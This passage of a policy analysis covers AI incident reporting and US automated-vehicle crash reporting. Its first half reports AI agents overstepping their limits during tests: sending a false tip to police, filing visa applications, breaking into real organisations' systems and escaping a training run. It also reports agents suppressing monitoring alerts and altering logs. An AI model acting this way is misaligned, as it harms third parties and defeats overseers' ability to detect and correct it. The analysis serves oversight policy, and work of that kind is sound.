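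The model therefore broke no explicit instruction, unless a false tip counts as destructive. The federal definition also covers implicit policies, and no developer would want a model to send the police invented evidence during a test. But the company could reply that the model was doing the task it had been given. The police department's software flagged the tip as spam before homicide investigators saw it, so the event could also count as a near miss.

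### Occurrence, detection and notification

The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. Seventy-two of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to the police passed before Anthropic knew.

If the tip had been reportable and the same deadlines had applied to telling the police, Anthropic would have met California's deadline of 15 days from discovery but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days. Even a rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, and most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the incident. To speed up detection, a law would have to require developers to monitor their tests or review the transcripts within a fixed time.

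The length of the delay is less certain for the visa applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, and Hoefer also gives May and August. PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the White House said Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. The 19 applications therefore went unnoticed for one to two months on most accounts, and for more than a year on PJ Media's. A compulsory field for the date of occurrence, which California's form has, would settle the date for anyone allowed to read the report.

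Anthropic took longer still to find one of its break-ins. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but SecurityWeek reports that the search missed a separate batch, which Anthropic came across in August while compiling material for METR. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Companies could disagree on whether this break-in was a control incident, since the model may have believed it was attacking a simulated target as instructed.

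OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to California's complaint against the company, as described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI's apology for reporting the access late suggests that the company knew about it for some time before telling the government. A legal deadline can shorten that delay, and Australia's planned duty to notify the affected organisation would do so directly.

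California alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, the company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Neither California's form nor New York's has a field for the time between detecting an incident and stopping it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

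On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests. The suit makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53. An incident can therefore fall below SB 53's reporting threshold and still expose the developer to a lawsuit by the state.

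Bonta described the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is the company's own count and does not mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks. The complaint adds that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents. If all 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the cases it knew about. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* also reports Bonta as saying that the company failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

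The figure also affects the debate over how many reports a state office could handle. Four companies together had disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by October. If one developer alone counts more than 80, a law without an injury requirement could bring in several times as many reports as expected from those disclosures, though some of the 80 may have been trivial.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties could reach $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

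OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and openly to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the breach a "warning shot" for the world. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they don't refute the allegations that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate and that it misled the public about them. No court has ruled on either allegation.

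### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara argues that governments should:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
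- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The case for reporting near misses rests partly on the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May. If that was a near miss, a duty to report it could have warned officials weeks before the breach in July. Outsiders also find near misses. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

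The Hugging Face breach was a successful intrusion. If California kept its injury requirements and added near misses, OpenAI would have to report such a breach only if it could have led to an injury or a catastrophe, and its lawyers could argue that it couldn't have. California would cover the breach more reliably by removing the injury requirement for loss of control.

Almost all of these cases happened during training or testing, so Kara is right that a law that ignored those stages would miss them. SB 53 already covers those stages, so his recommendation would change more in the EU, where the AI Act exempts much testing before a product's release. The recommendation should also settle who reports when someone other than the developer runs the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an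 incident from its own testing in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A developer might not know about such an event unless the evaluator reported it to them.

These cases strongly support independent investigations, because OpenAI set limits on METR and Redwood. Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing material for outsiders, which is another reason for such investigations. Regular audits might have a similar effect. Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits. He told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach, though he wrote it and has an interest in saying so.

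Better attribution would have helped most with the police tip. The model left the name and contact fields blank, and the department did not know an AI had written the tip until Anthropic called. If Anthropic's test agents had identified themselves to the websites they visited, the police could have contacted the company in July. Identifiers would do less against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which used stolen credentials and could presumably avoid showing one.

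In August, Anthropic found the January break-in only because it still had the transcripts. Under a rule that let developers delete test records after six months, the evidence might have been gone by then. Keeping logs is not enough if agents can alter them, as METR found at OpenAI. The federal guidance therefore recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, Hoefer notes, but it is voluntary.

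OpenAI's escape of 20 September supports Kara's call for someone to check that fixes work, because it came after the company had introduced what it called security hardening. After its October disclosures, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect such behaviour. There is also some evidence that sharing lessons works. Anthropic began its review in July, the month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and then urged other labs to do the same.

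Kara's proposals concentrate on frontier developers, who in most of these cases could search their own records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers cannot observe what happens when other people run open-weight models, which anyone can download. They want reporting duties to cover every company in the chain that supplies and deploys a system. They also argue that autonomy, tools and setting are better guides to an agent's risk than the computing power used to train its model. The police tip gives this some support, since it required only permission to submit forms and no hacking.

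### Candid reports as evidence in court

Companies have a serious objection to more detailed reports. As Hoefer explains, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. These details help people prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove a case.

California's lawsuit shows that a developer's disclosures can be used against it in court. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta also cites the company's disclosure about agents that suppressed monitoring alerts. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has separately sued OpenAI over the breach, in a case the company calls "completely without merit". Lawyers at other developers could reasonably advise them to disclose no more than the law requires.

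Kara proposes piloting safe harbours. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US think tank IAPS, likewise suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The scope of this protection is difficult to set, because if it covered the incident itself, a developer could run a reckless test, report the result promptly and avoid liability to its victims.

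A narrower safe harbour would keep the report out of court but let plaintiffs use other evidence. That would be workable for Hugging Face, which reconstructed the attack itself, but not for the Philadelphia police, who had only an anonymous message in a spam folder. A legislature could require a short notice to the victim, admissible in court, and protect only the fuller analysis that the developer sends to the authority. Aviation's confidential reporting scheme similarly separates learning from punishment.

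### How many events went unreported

A few publicised cases cannot show how often agents get out of control. Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from the victims, independent researchers, AI companies and government evaluators. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Nobody knows how many similar events left no trace a journalist could find, or occurred at companies that never searched their records.

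A rough estimate from OpenAI's figures is that the share *p* of the company's incidents that the public heard about was at most 27 / 80, or about 34%. The true share was lower if OpenAI's monitors missed any incidents, which Anthropic's first search shows can easily happen.

Even with a complete count of incidents, a meaningful rate also depends on which transcripts are included. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, or one in about 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search covered far more transcripts, many of which probably gave the model little opportunity to break in.

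The timing of the disclosures is also misleading. Reports of rogue agents multiplied after July 2026, but that was when Anthropic started looking for them, and its searches found events from as far back as January. The number of known incidents would have risen that summer even if agents had misbehaved at a constant rate all year.

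## How the US cut back crash reporting for automated vehicles

The US duty to report crashes involving automated vehicles offers an example of what happens when a government relaxes a reporting duty after years of use, which the duties on AI developers are too new to provide. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, narrowed the crash reporting duty in June 2025, when it had been in force for almost four years. Companies must still report crashes that kill someone or send someone to hospital, but they have more time to do so. They no longer have to report some less serious crashes.

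The duty covers two types of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it.

### The 2021 order and the changes of 2023

The duty to report crashes dates from NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). Congress had already let the agency order anyone to file reports on vehicle safety, so NHTSA needed neither a new law nor a regulation. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and only companies it has served must report. Six weeks later, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved the reports to an online portal without changing the substance.

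Under the original order, companies had one day to report any crash that caused a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment or a tow-away, or that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that ADS companies objected to how NHTSA classified some crashes and found it onerous to report minor ones. The companies complained especially about reporting crashes that injured nobody but ended in a tow, sometimes for reasons unrelated to severity. For example, a company might tow a test vehicle after a scrape to check its sensors.

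NHTSA asked for comments in September 2021. Respondents included the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members make about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the US. That December, NHTSA (2021) decided to allow five days instead of one to report crashes with only a tow-away or an air bag deployment, citing the public comments and its own experience with the reports. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) put the change into effect in May 2023.

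Walters and Watkins confirm that industry had sought the longer deadline, which is fairly direct evidence that its objections led to a looser requirement. But companies still had to report every kind of crash they had to report before the amendment. The 2023 order also made clear that a system counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not turn on.

### What companies must report now

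The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which the agency issued on 24 April 2025 and which took effect on 16 June. A company that learns of a crash has to work through four steps:

1. **Crash.** The event must be a physical impact on a public road in the US that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle need not touch anything. If it brakes sharply and the car behind swerves into a wall, it is involved in the crash if someone alleges that its braking contributed. A near miss does not count.
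2. **Engagement.** The ADS or Level 2 system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. The margin catches cases in which the system hands control back to the driver just before the impact.
3. **Serious outcome.** The company must report within five calendar days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital for treatment, set off an air bag or struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For vehicles with an ADS, a tow-away also counts. The person or vehicle affected can be any of those in the crash.
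4. **Lesser ADS crashes.** If none of these things happened but an ADS vehicle was in a crash that damaged property, the company must report by the 15th of the following month if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

Level 2 crashes without one of the outcomes in step 3 are not reportable.

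The $1,000 rule mainly exempts crashes in which someone else hits the ADS vehicle. If a human driver bumps a driverless taxi at a red light and does $600 of damage, the taxi company does not have to report it, but the company must report a crash in which the taxi reverses into a post and does $200 of damage.

The reporting period starts much earlier than under the AI laws. A company has "notice" of a crash when it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. If a customer complained on 3 March about a crash that set off an air bag, the report would be due on 8 March, even if the company's engineers did not confirm until April that the system was engaged. New York's 72 hours may not start until an AI developer has determined that an incident occurred. Late, incomplete or untruthful crash reports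 can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the 2025 amendment removed

The table compares the orders of 2023 and 2025.

| Subject | 2023 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | 1 day, with an updated report on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | Any involvement, including allegedly causing the crash; 1 day, with an update on day 10 | Only if a vehicle strikes the person; 5 days |
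| Air bag deployment, with none of the above | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 5 days | Not reportable |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000 or an exception applies |
| Other Level 2 crashes | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Later updates | Any materially new information, for every report | Five-day reports only, for nine listed fields |
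| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each must report | One report, unless another company has materially different information |
| Fields a company may ask to keep confidential | Hardware and software versions; whether the system was within its design conditions; narrative | Name of the automation version; whether the system was within its design conditions; narrative |

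If a car with a Level 2 system engaged hits a barrier and has to be towed, but the driver is unhurt and no air bags deploy, the manufacturer does not have to report the crash under the current order. It would have had to under the 2023 order. If the car were a driverless taxi, the company would still have to report the crash within five days. The tow-away rule is unchanged only for vehicles with an ADS, although the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes it as unchanged.

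The narrower wording on vulnerable road users has attracted less attention, but it also exempts some Level 2 crashes from reporting. For example, a cyclist might swerve in front of a Level 2 car, so that the car brakes and the vehicle behind runs into it. Neither vehicle hits the cyclist, nobody needs to go to hospital and no air bag deploys. In 2023 the manufacturer had to report this crash within one day because the cyclist had allegedly contributed to it, but now it doesn't have to. A regulator might want to know about such crashes if a system tends to brake too hard for cyclists.

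Some of the other cuts lose little information. If a carmaker and a software supplier report the same facts about the same crash, NHTSA gains nothing from the second report and has to work out that the two match. The monthly confirmations were more useful than their content suggests, because without them NHTSA cannot tell from the reports alone whether a company had no crashes or forgot to report them.

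### The form and its confidential fields

NHTSA also shortened the report form by removing items that it did not consider critical to safety. Companies must complete every field that remains. If they lack an answer when the report is due, they must explain why. They must later update a five-day report if they learn something materially new about any of these:

- the vehicle's identification number;
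- whether the system was engaged;
- the source of the information;
- the highest severity of injury that anyone alleges;
- damage to the vehicle;
- the vehicle's movement before the crash;
- air bag deployment in any vehicle involved;
- what data are available;
- the narrative.

The change in the version field may matter to anyone studying what causes crashes. In 2023 a company could ask to keep the system's hardware and software versions confidential. The corresponding item in 2025 is the name of the automation version, "such as a trade name or other designator". A trade name can stay the same through many software updates, so two crashes reported under one name may involve different software.

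A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold all or part of the narrative and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions its system was built for). It must mark the confidential words and send a separate request with supporting evidence, and NHTSA can refuse the request. These three fields are among the most useful for understanding why a crash happened. If a company redacts all of them, an outsider can still see how severe the crash was and which car was involved, but may have no idea what went wrong.

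NHTSA publishes everything else except personal information and updates the data monthly, so critics of the 2025 amendment could count the crashes it would remove. California's reports on AI incidents are confidential, so if the state raised its reporting threshold, nobody outside government could count the incidents that would be removed.

### The case for less reporting

NHTSA wrote in its 2023 order that the search for safety defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". When it amended the order in 2025, it left that passage out and wrote instead that the revisions would "maintain the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens". The Department of Transportation announced the amendment as part of a new framework for automated vehicles. Mayer Brown's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025) lists removing unnecessary regulatory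 barriers to innovation as one of the framework's principles.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, gives the fullest defence of the changes. The agency had read thousands of reports since 2021 and concluded that reports of "fender benders" with minor damage were less likely to help it find defects. Receiving fewer of these reports would let its staff concentrate on severe crashes. The agency could still learn of minor crashes from complaints or the news, and a separate law still required manufacturers to report known safety defects.

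This reasoning fits the $1,000 rule better than it fits Level 2 tow-aways, since a car that cannot be driven away often has more than minor damage. NHTSA says it treats tow-aways differently because an ADS does all the driving and so needs closer oversight. That explains why ADS companies should report more than Level 2 manufacturers, but not why tow-aways stopped being useful for Level 2 after four years. ADS companies made the known complaint that tow-aways are a poor indicator of severity, yet they must still report them.

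NHTSA estimates that crash reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, 39% less than the earlier 31,319. Of the 12,111 hours saved, 5,639 come from categories of work that the amendment abolished. The rest is harder to attribute to the amendment alone, because NHTSA also assumed that companies had become more efficient and revised its estimates based on experience. Even the earlier figure was modest for an industry of this size. At 2,000 working hours per employee per year, it equals about 16 full-time employees across more than 100 companies, compared with about 10 now.

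### Tesla's interest in the change

The order's future was in doubt before the amendment. Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing it, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). Reuters also cited two people familiar with Tesla executives' thinking, who said the company believed NHTSA presented the data in a way that misled consumers about Tesla's safety. *Tesla won’t have to report as many Level 2 crashes* (2025) repeats this account and adds that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent at least $277 million to back Trump's candidacy. Musk then led the government's cost-cutting office, which fired about 30 NHTSA employees, many of them in a department that assessed the risks of self-driving cars.

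Tesla thus had a motive and unusual access to the administration, but neither shows that it obtained the amendment. The department kept the order that the transition team reportedly wanted to abolish, and it kept publishing the data that Tesla reportedly disliked. NHTSA cites earlier public comments among its reasons for the changes, but it doesn't name any company that asked for the cut in reporting of Level 2 tow-away crashes. The evidence linking industry requests to the regulator's decision is therefore weaker for 2025 than for 2023.

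Tesla had the most to gain because it filed most of the Level 2 reports, accounting for 2,030 of the 2,359 crashes reported between July 2021 and the amendment (86%). Tesla has sold many cars with Level 2 systems, and its drivers probably use them a great deal. Because the number of crashes depends partly on how much people use each system, Tesla's share does not show that its systems are more dangerous than other companies'.

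Tesla probably also learns of a larger share of its crashes. A manufacturer has to report only the crashes it has notice of. Tesla's cars can send it data wirelessly (telematics), whereas a manufacturer without such data may have to wait for a complaint or a lawsuit. If two manufacturers have equally safe systems and their customers drive the same distance with them, but one learns of 90% of reportable crashes and the other of 15%, the first will file six times as many reports, so monitoring its cars more closely can make a company look worse than its competitor.

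Tesla's complaint about misleading comparisons therefore has some basis. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and it does not collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The reports alone cannot show whether Tesla's rate would be higher or lower than its competitors' after correcting for mileage and telematics.

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, also thinks the data are incomplete, but it argues that NHTSA should have fixed this before reducing the requirements. It says many companies have "drastically underreported" crashes. Its criticism is persuasive on this point, since cutting Tesla's tow-away reports does nothing to bring in the crashes that other manufacturers miss. Gautam (2025), in *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla*, quotes Michael Brooks, head of the Center for Auto Safety,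 who compares the cut to ignoring warning signs in a faulty product "until someone gets seriously hurt".

### The count of 240 crashes

The best-known estimate of what the amendment removed comes from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group. It searched NHTSA's database for Tesla crashes that ended in a tow-away, then excluded any that involved an injury, death, vulnerable road user or air bag deployment. That left 240 of Tesla's 2,030 crashes, or 12%. Gautam gives the same figures, but they come from the same search, so they do not independently confirm the estimate.

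The figure of 240 counts past crashes that would not have been reportable under the new rule, and it is probably too low even for Tesla. The Advocates excluded every crash with an injury, but under the current order an injury requires a report only if someone goes to hospital. Their search therefore missed tow-away crashes that are no longer reportable, such as one in which a passenger was bruised and went home. It also left out crashes that involved a cyclist or pedestrian whom no vehicle struck.

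The figure undercounts the industry's total even more, because the search covered only Tesla. Other manufacturers had reported 329 crashes, some of which were presumably tow-aways of the same type. Tesla's 240 crashes make up about 10% of all Level 2 crashes reported.

The count also helps estimate how much work the cut saves. NHTSA now expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year, each taking two hours to prepare. If tow-aways like Tesla's 240 would still make up a tenth of the total, restoring them would add about 410 reports and 820 hours a year, raising the whole industry's reporting burden by 4%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, for the reasons above. Even so, the most criticised part of the amendment seems to account for little of the time saved.

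### The order since 2025

NHTSA has not narrowed the order again, but the order's legal force was briefly uncertain. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public, and the approval for crash reports ran for three years from 6 March 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection, but in May it asked to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, according to the May notice, so a company could have argued that it did not have to report during any lapse.

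NHTSA received 14 comments on the March notice, four of them from one person. One commenter wanted to drop Level 2 systems from the order. NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. Consumer Reports argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reporting "remains essential". NHTSA also declined to add near misses, mileage or independent checks of the reports, mostly because of the extra work, and said it would keep the order "in its current form at this time".

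In one of its replies, NHTSA said it kept the 30-second rule partly because a different period could make it hard to compare new reports with old ones. The same objection applies to its 2025 decision to drop Level 2 tow-aways.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation. It would then normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments before changing the reporting duty, so a later administration could not cut or extend it as quickly. The plan is already behind schedule. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, written when the order was due to expire in April 2026, predicted a proposal that November, but in May 2026 the agency still described the rule as planned. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up of 19 November, lists a proposal on lights for automated vehicles but mentions no change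 to crash reporting. That omission is weak evidence that the 2025 version is still in force, but it fits the other signs. That version expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews or replaces it.

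## What the crash data can still show after the change

NHTSA's crash reports can still show some trends across the June 2025 change, such as whether crashes that set off an air bag are becoming more common. They can't show whether the same is true of crashes in which a car with a Level 2 system needs towing, because companies no longer report those crashes unless something more serious also happened. The total numbers of reports, which are the easiest figures to find, are not comparable before and after the change.

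### A 12% fall with no change in safety

Of the 2,030 Tesla crashes reported before the amendment, 240 were tow-aways that the new rule apparently would not have covered. If the same 2,030 crashes happened again, Tesla would have to report only 1,790. The count would fall by 12%, although the cars were exactly as safe as before. In the notation introduced earlier, the reported share *p* falls while use *E* and harm per unit of use *r* stay the same:

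*N*₂ / *N*₁ = *p*₂ / *p*₁ = 1,790 / 2,030 ≈ 0.88

A break like this can also hide a real increase in crashes. If every type of crash became 10% more frequent, Tesla would report 1,969 crashes (1,790 × 1.1), 3% fewer than before the change. Crashes would have to rise by more than 13% before the new count exceeded the old one.

The break is also larger for some companies than for others. Tesla learns through telematics of many tow-aways that other manufacturers would never hear about. Its count would therefore fall more than theirs, and its record would seem to improve by comparison even if no one's cars had changed.

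### Filtering the old reports by the new rule

An analyst can make the old and new counts comparable by discarding the old reports that would not meet the new criteria. In the example, this means comparing 1,969 with 1,790 instead of 2,030, which shows the 10% rise. But this works only if the old form recorded each of the new criteria separately.

| Criterion in the 2025 order | Where the older reports recorded it | Can an analyst filter by it? |
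|---|---|---|
| Air bag deployment | A field of its own | Yes |
| Tow-away | Fields for each vehicle | Yes |
| Transport to hospital | A scale of injury severity | Roughly |
| Vulnerable road user struck | The type of crash partner, and the narrative | Mostly |
| Damage above $1,000 | The wording of the narrative | Only by guessing |

The injury severity recorded in the older reports is a poor guide to whether anyone was treated in hospital. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied ADS crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. In 56 of the 736 crashes in their final sample, the worst injury was "minor", and in another 20 the severity was unknown but not fatal. A minor injury may be a bruise treated at home or a cut stitched in hospital, and only the second makes a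 crash reportable under the new rule.

Damage is even harder to judge, because the old rule set no minimum and companies described it however they liked. In an April 2026 letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) complained that "minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes something like a broken rear windshield. Companies had redacted nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read, some of them completely.

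The old order put crashes into two categories, a serious one with short reporting deadlines and a lesser one with monthly reports. The published data did not show each report's category, so researchers could learn it only from the narrative, if at all. A field for the category would have made the filtering much easier. IIHS asked NHTSA to add one because the serious category corresponds more closely to the crashes that human drivers report to the police.

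### What no filter can restore

Analysts can filter the old data to match the new rule, but they cannot add back the Level 2 tow-aways that manufacturers never reported in 2026. They could divide the new total by 0.88 to estimate what the old rule would have produced. This assumes that tow-aways still make up 12% of crashes, so the estimate cannot show whether tow-aways have become more or less common.

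A regulator can avoid much of this by running both rules in parallel for a few months and measuring how much the new rule reduces the count. NHTSA switched rules on 16 June 2025 without an overlap.

Analysts also can't study details that the reporting form didn't collect. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that once a system is in use, information about its failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. For example, if a report gives only a system's trade name and not its software version, nobody can work out years later whether an update fixed the fault.

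NHTSA warns users about some of these problems. According to its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, reports that companies have submitted since 16 June 2025 are in new files with the new fields, and older reports are in an archive. The new files can therefore include late reports of earlier crashes. The published dates give only the month and year, so an analyst cannot tell from the date alone whether a crash in June 2025 happened before or after the change.

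The agency also changed how it sorts crashes for its charts. It used to show a crash as an ADS crash if the company had described the vehicle as equipped with an ADS, but it now goes by the type of system engaged before the crash. Some companies had confused the two types of system in earlier reports, and NHTSA was working with them on corrections. The charts leave out reports where the type of system is unknown. A crash can therefore move from one chart to another, or disappear from both, only because its classification changed.

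The rule against duplicate reports also means that the number of reports before the change can't be compared directly with the number after it. Under the old order, General Motors filed a second report for each crash involving its subsidiary Cruise, and the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers did the same for crashes in supervised driving. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, 42% fewer. Some of the surplus records were updates, which companies still have to file, so the new rule will reduce the number of reports by less than that, even if the number of crashes stays the same.

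### Jang's attempt to join the files

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint from November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to combine the old and new files. It compares the types of crash that ADS vehicles and human drivers have. Jang started with 3,773 reports and removed superseded versions, crashes in parking lots and reports in which the system was not verifiably engaged. The remaining 3,031 reports described 2,668 separate incidents. Jang then used the narratives to exclude 218 incidents that were not crashes, happened on private property or occurred under manual control, which left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to August 2026.

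Companies fill in the form's driver-type field differently for driverless trips. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator, although its cars also had nobody at the wheel. A researcher who counts only "none" as driverless finds 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including crashes listed with a remote operator brings the total to 576, and Waymo's share falls to 79%.

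The choice of which companies to include can reverse a trend. Teoh and colleagues counted the driverless crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo had 16 in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Cruise had 38 in 2023 and none in 2024, because it had stopped its driverless service in October 2023. The count nearly triples if it includes only Waymo, but falls from 54 to 47 if it includes both companies.

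### What a tow does to the figures

The definition of a severe crash matters even more. Jang first counted a crash as severe if it caused at least a suspected minor injury, set off an air bag or ended in a tow, and 42.9% of the 2,450 incidents qualified. When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle needed it, the share dropped to 15.7%.

In 791 of the incidents only the ADS vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. If damage alone determined towing, the pattern would probably be reversed, because usually the ADS vehicle is stationary and the other vehicle runs into it. The gap supports the companies' old complaint that a tow is a poor measure of severity.

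Jang compared ADS vehicles with human drivers using only crashes from 2021 to 2024, because the federal data on human crashes end in 2024. Subtracting the ADS counts for those years from the totals gives the figures for 2025 and 2026, though the preprint does not compare the earlier ADS crashes with the later ones.

| What counts as severe | 2021–2024 (828 incidents) | 2025 to August 2026 (1,622 incidents) |
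|---|---|---|
| Injury, air bag, or a tow of either vehicle | 29.3% | 49.9% |
| Injury, air bag, or a tow of the other vehicle | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Injury or air bag | 12.4% | 13.3% |

The amendment explains some of the increase in the first row, because it removed minor crashes from the total starting in mid-June 2025. That should raise all three shares by about the same proportion, but the first rose by 70%, the second by 14% and the third by 7%. Most of the increase in the first row therefore comes from crashes that count as severe only because the ADS vehicle was towed, so that row alone does not show that ADS crashes became far more severe. Companies may have begun to tow their vehicles more readily, or a different mix of companies may have filed the reports, but the counts do not show which.

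### Narratives that leave things out

Researchers often use the narrative to fill gaps left by the fixed fields. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge from the narratives whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer should have been yes whenever an air bag deployed, but it was no for 20 of the 112 crashes in which the fixed field recorded a deployment. None of those 20 narratives mentioned the air bag. The narratives also omitted an injury in at least 7.5% of the crashes that had one, and police involvement in at least 46% of the crashes for which the company had named a police agency.

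The companies write the narratives, and their wording influenced the model. In 26 crashes, the point-of-contact fields showed that the ADS vehicle had hit the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these from the text, even though its instructions were to ignore blame and look only at the contact. Jang therefore used the fixed fields to decide which vehicle hit which. If a regulator deletes a fixed field because companies can put the same information in the narrative, much of that information may never appear.

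The preprint has a single author, and the machine coding adds errors. The model classified crash types correctly in 74% of the cases Jang could check against the fixed fields. When Jang added details that should have made no difference, such as a bare statement that the vehicles were damaged, the model changed its judgement on police reporting in about 18% of cases.

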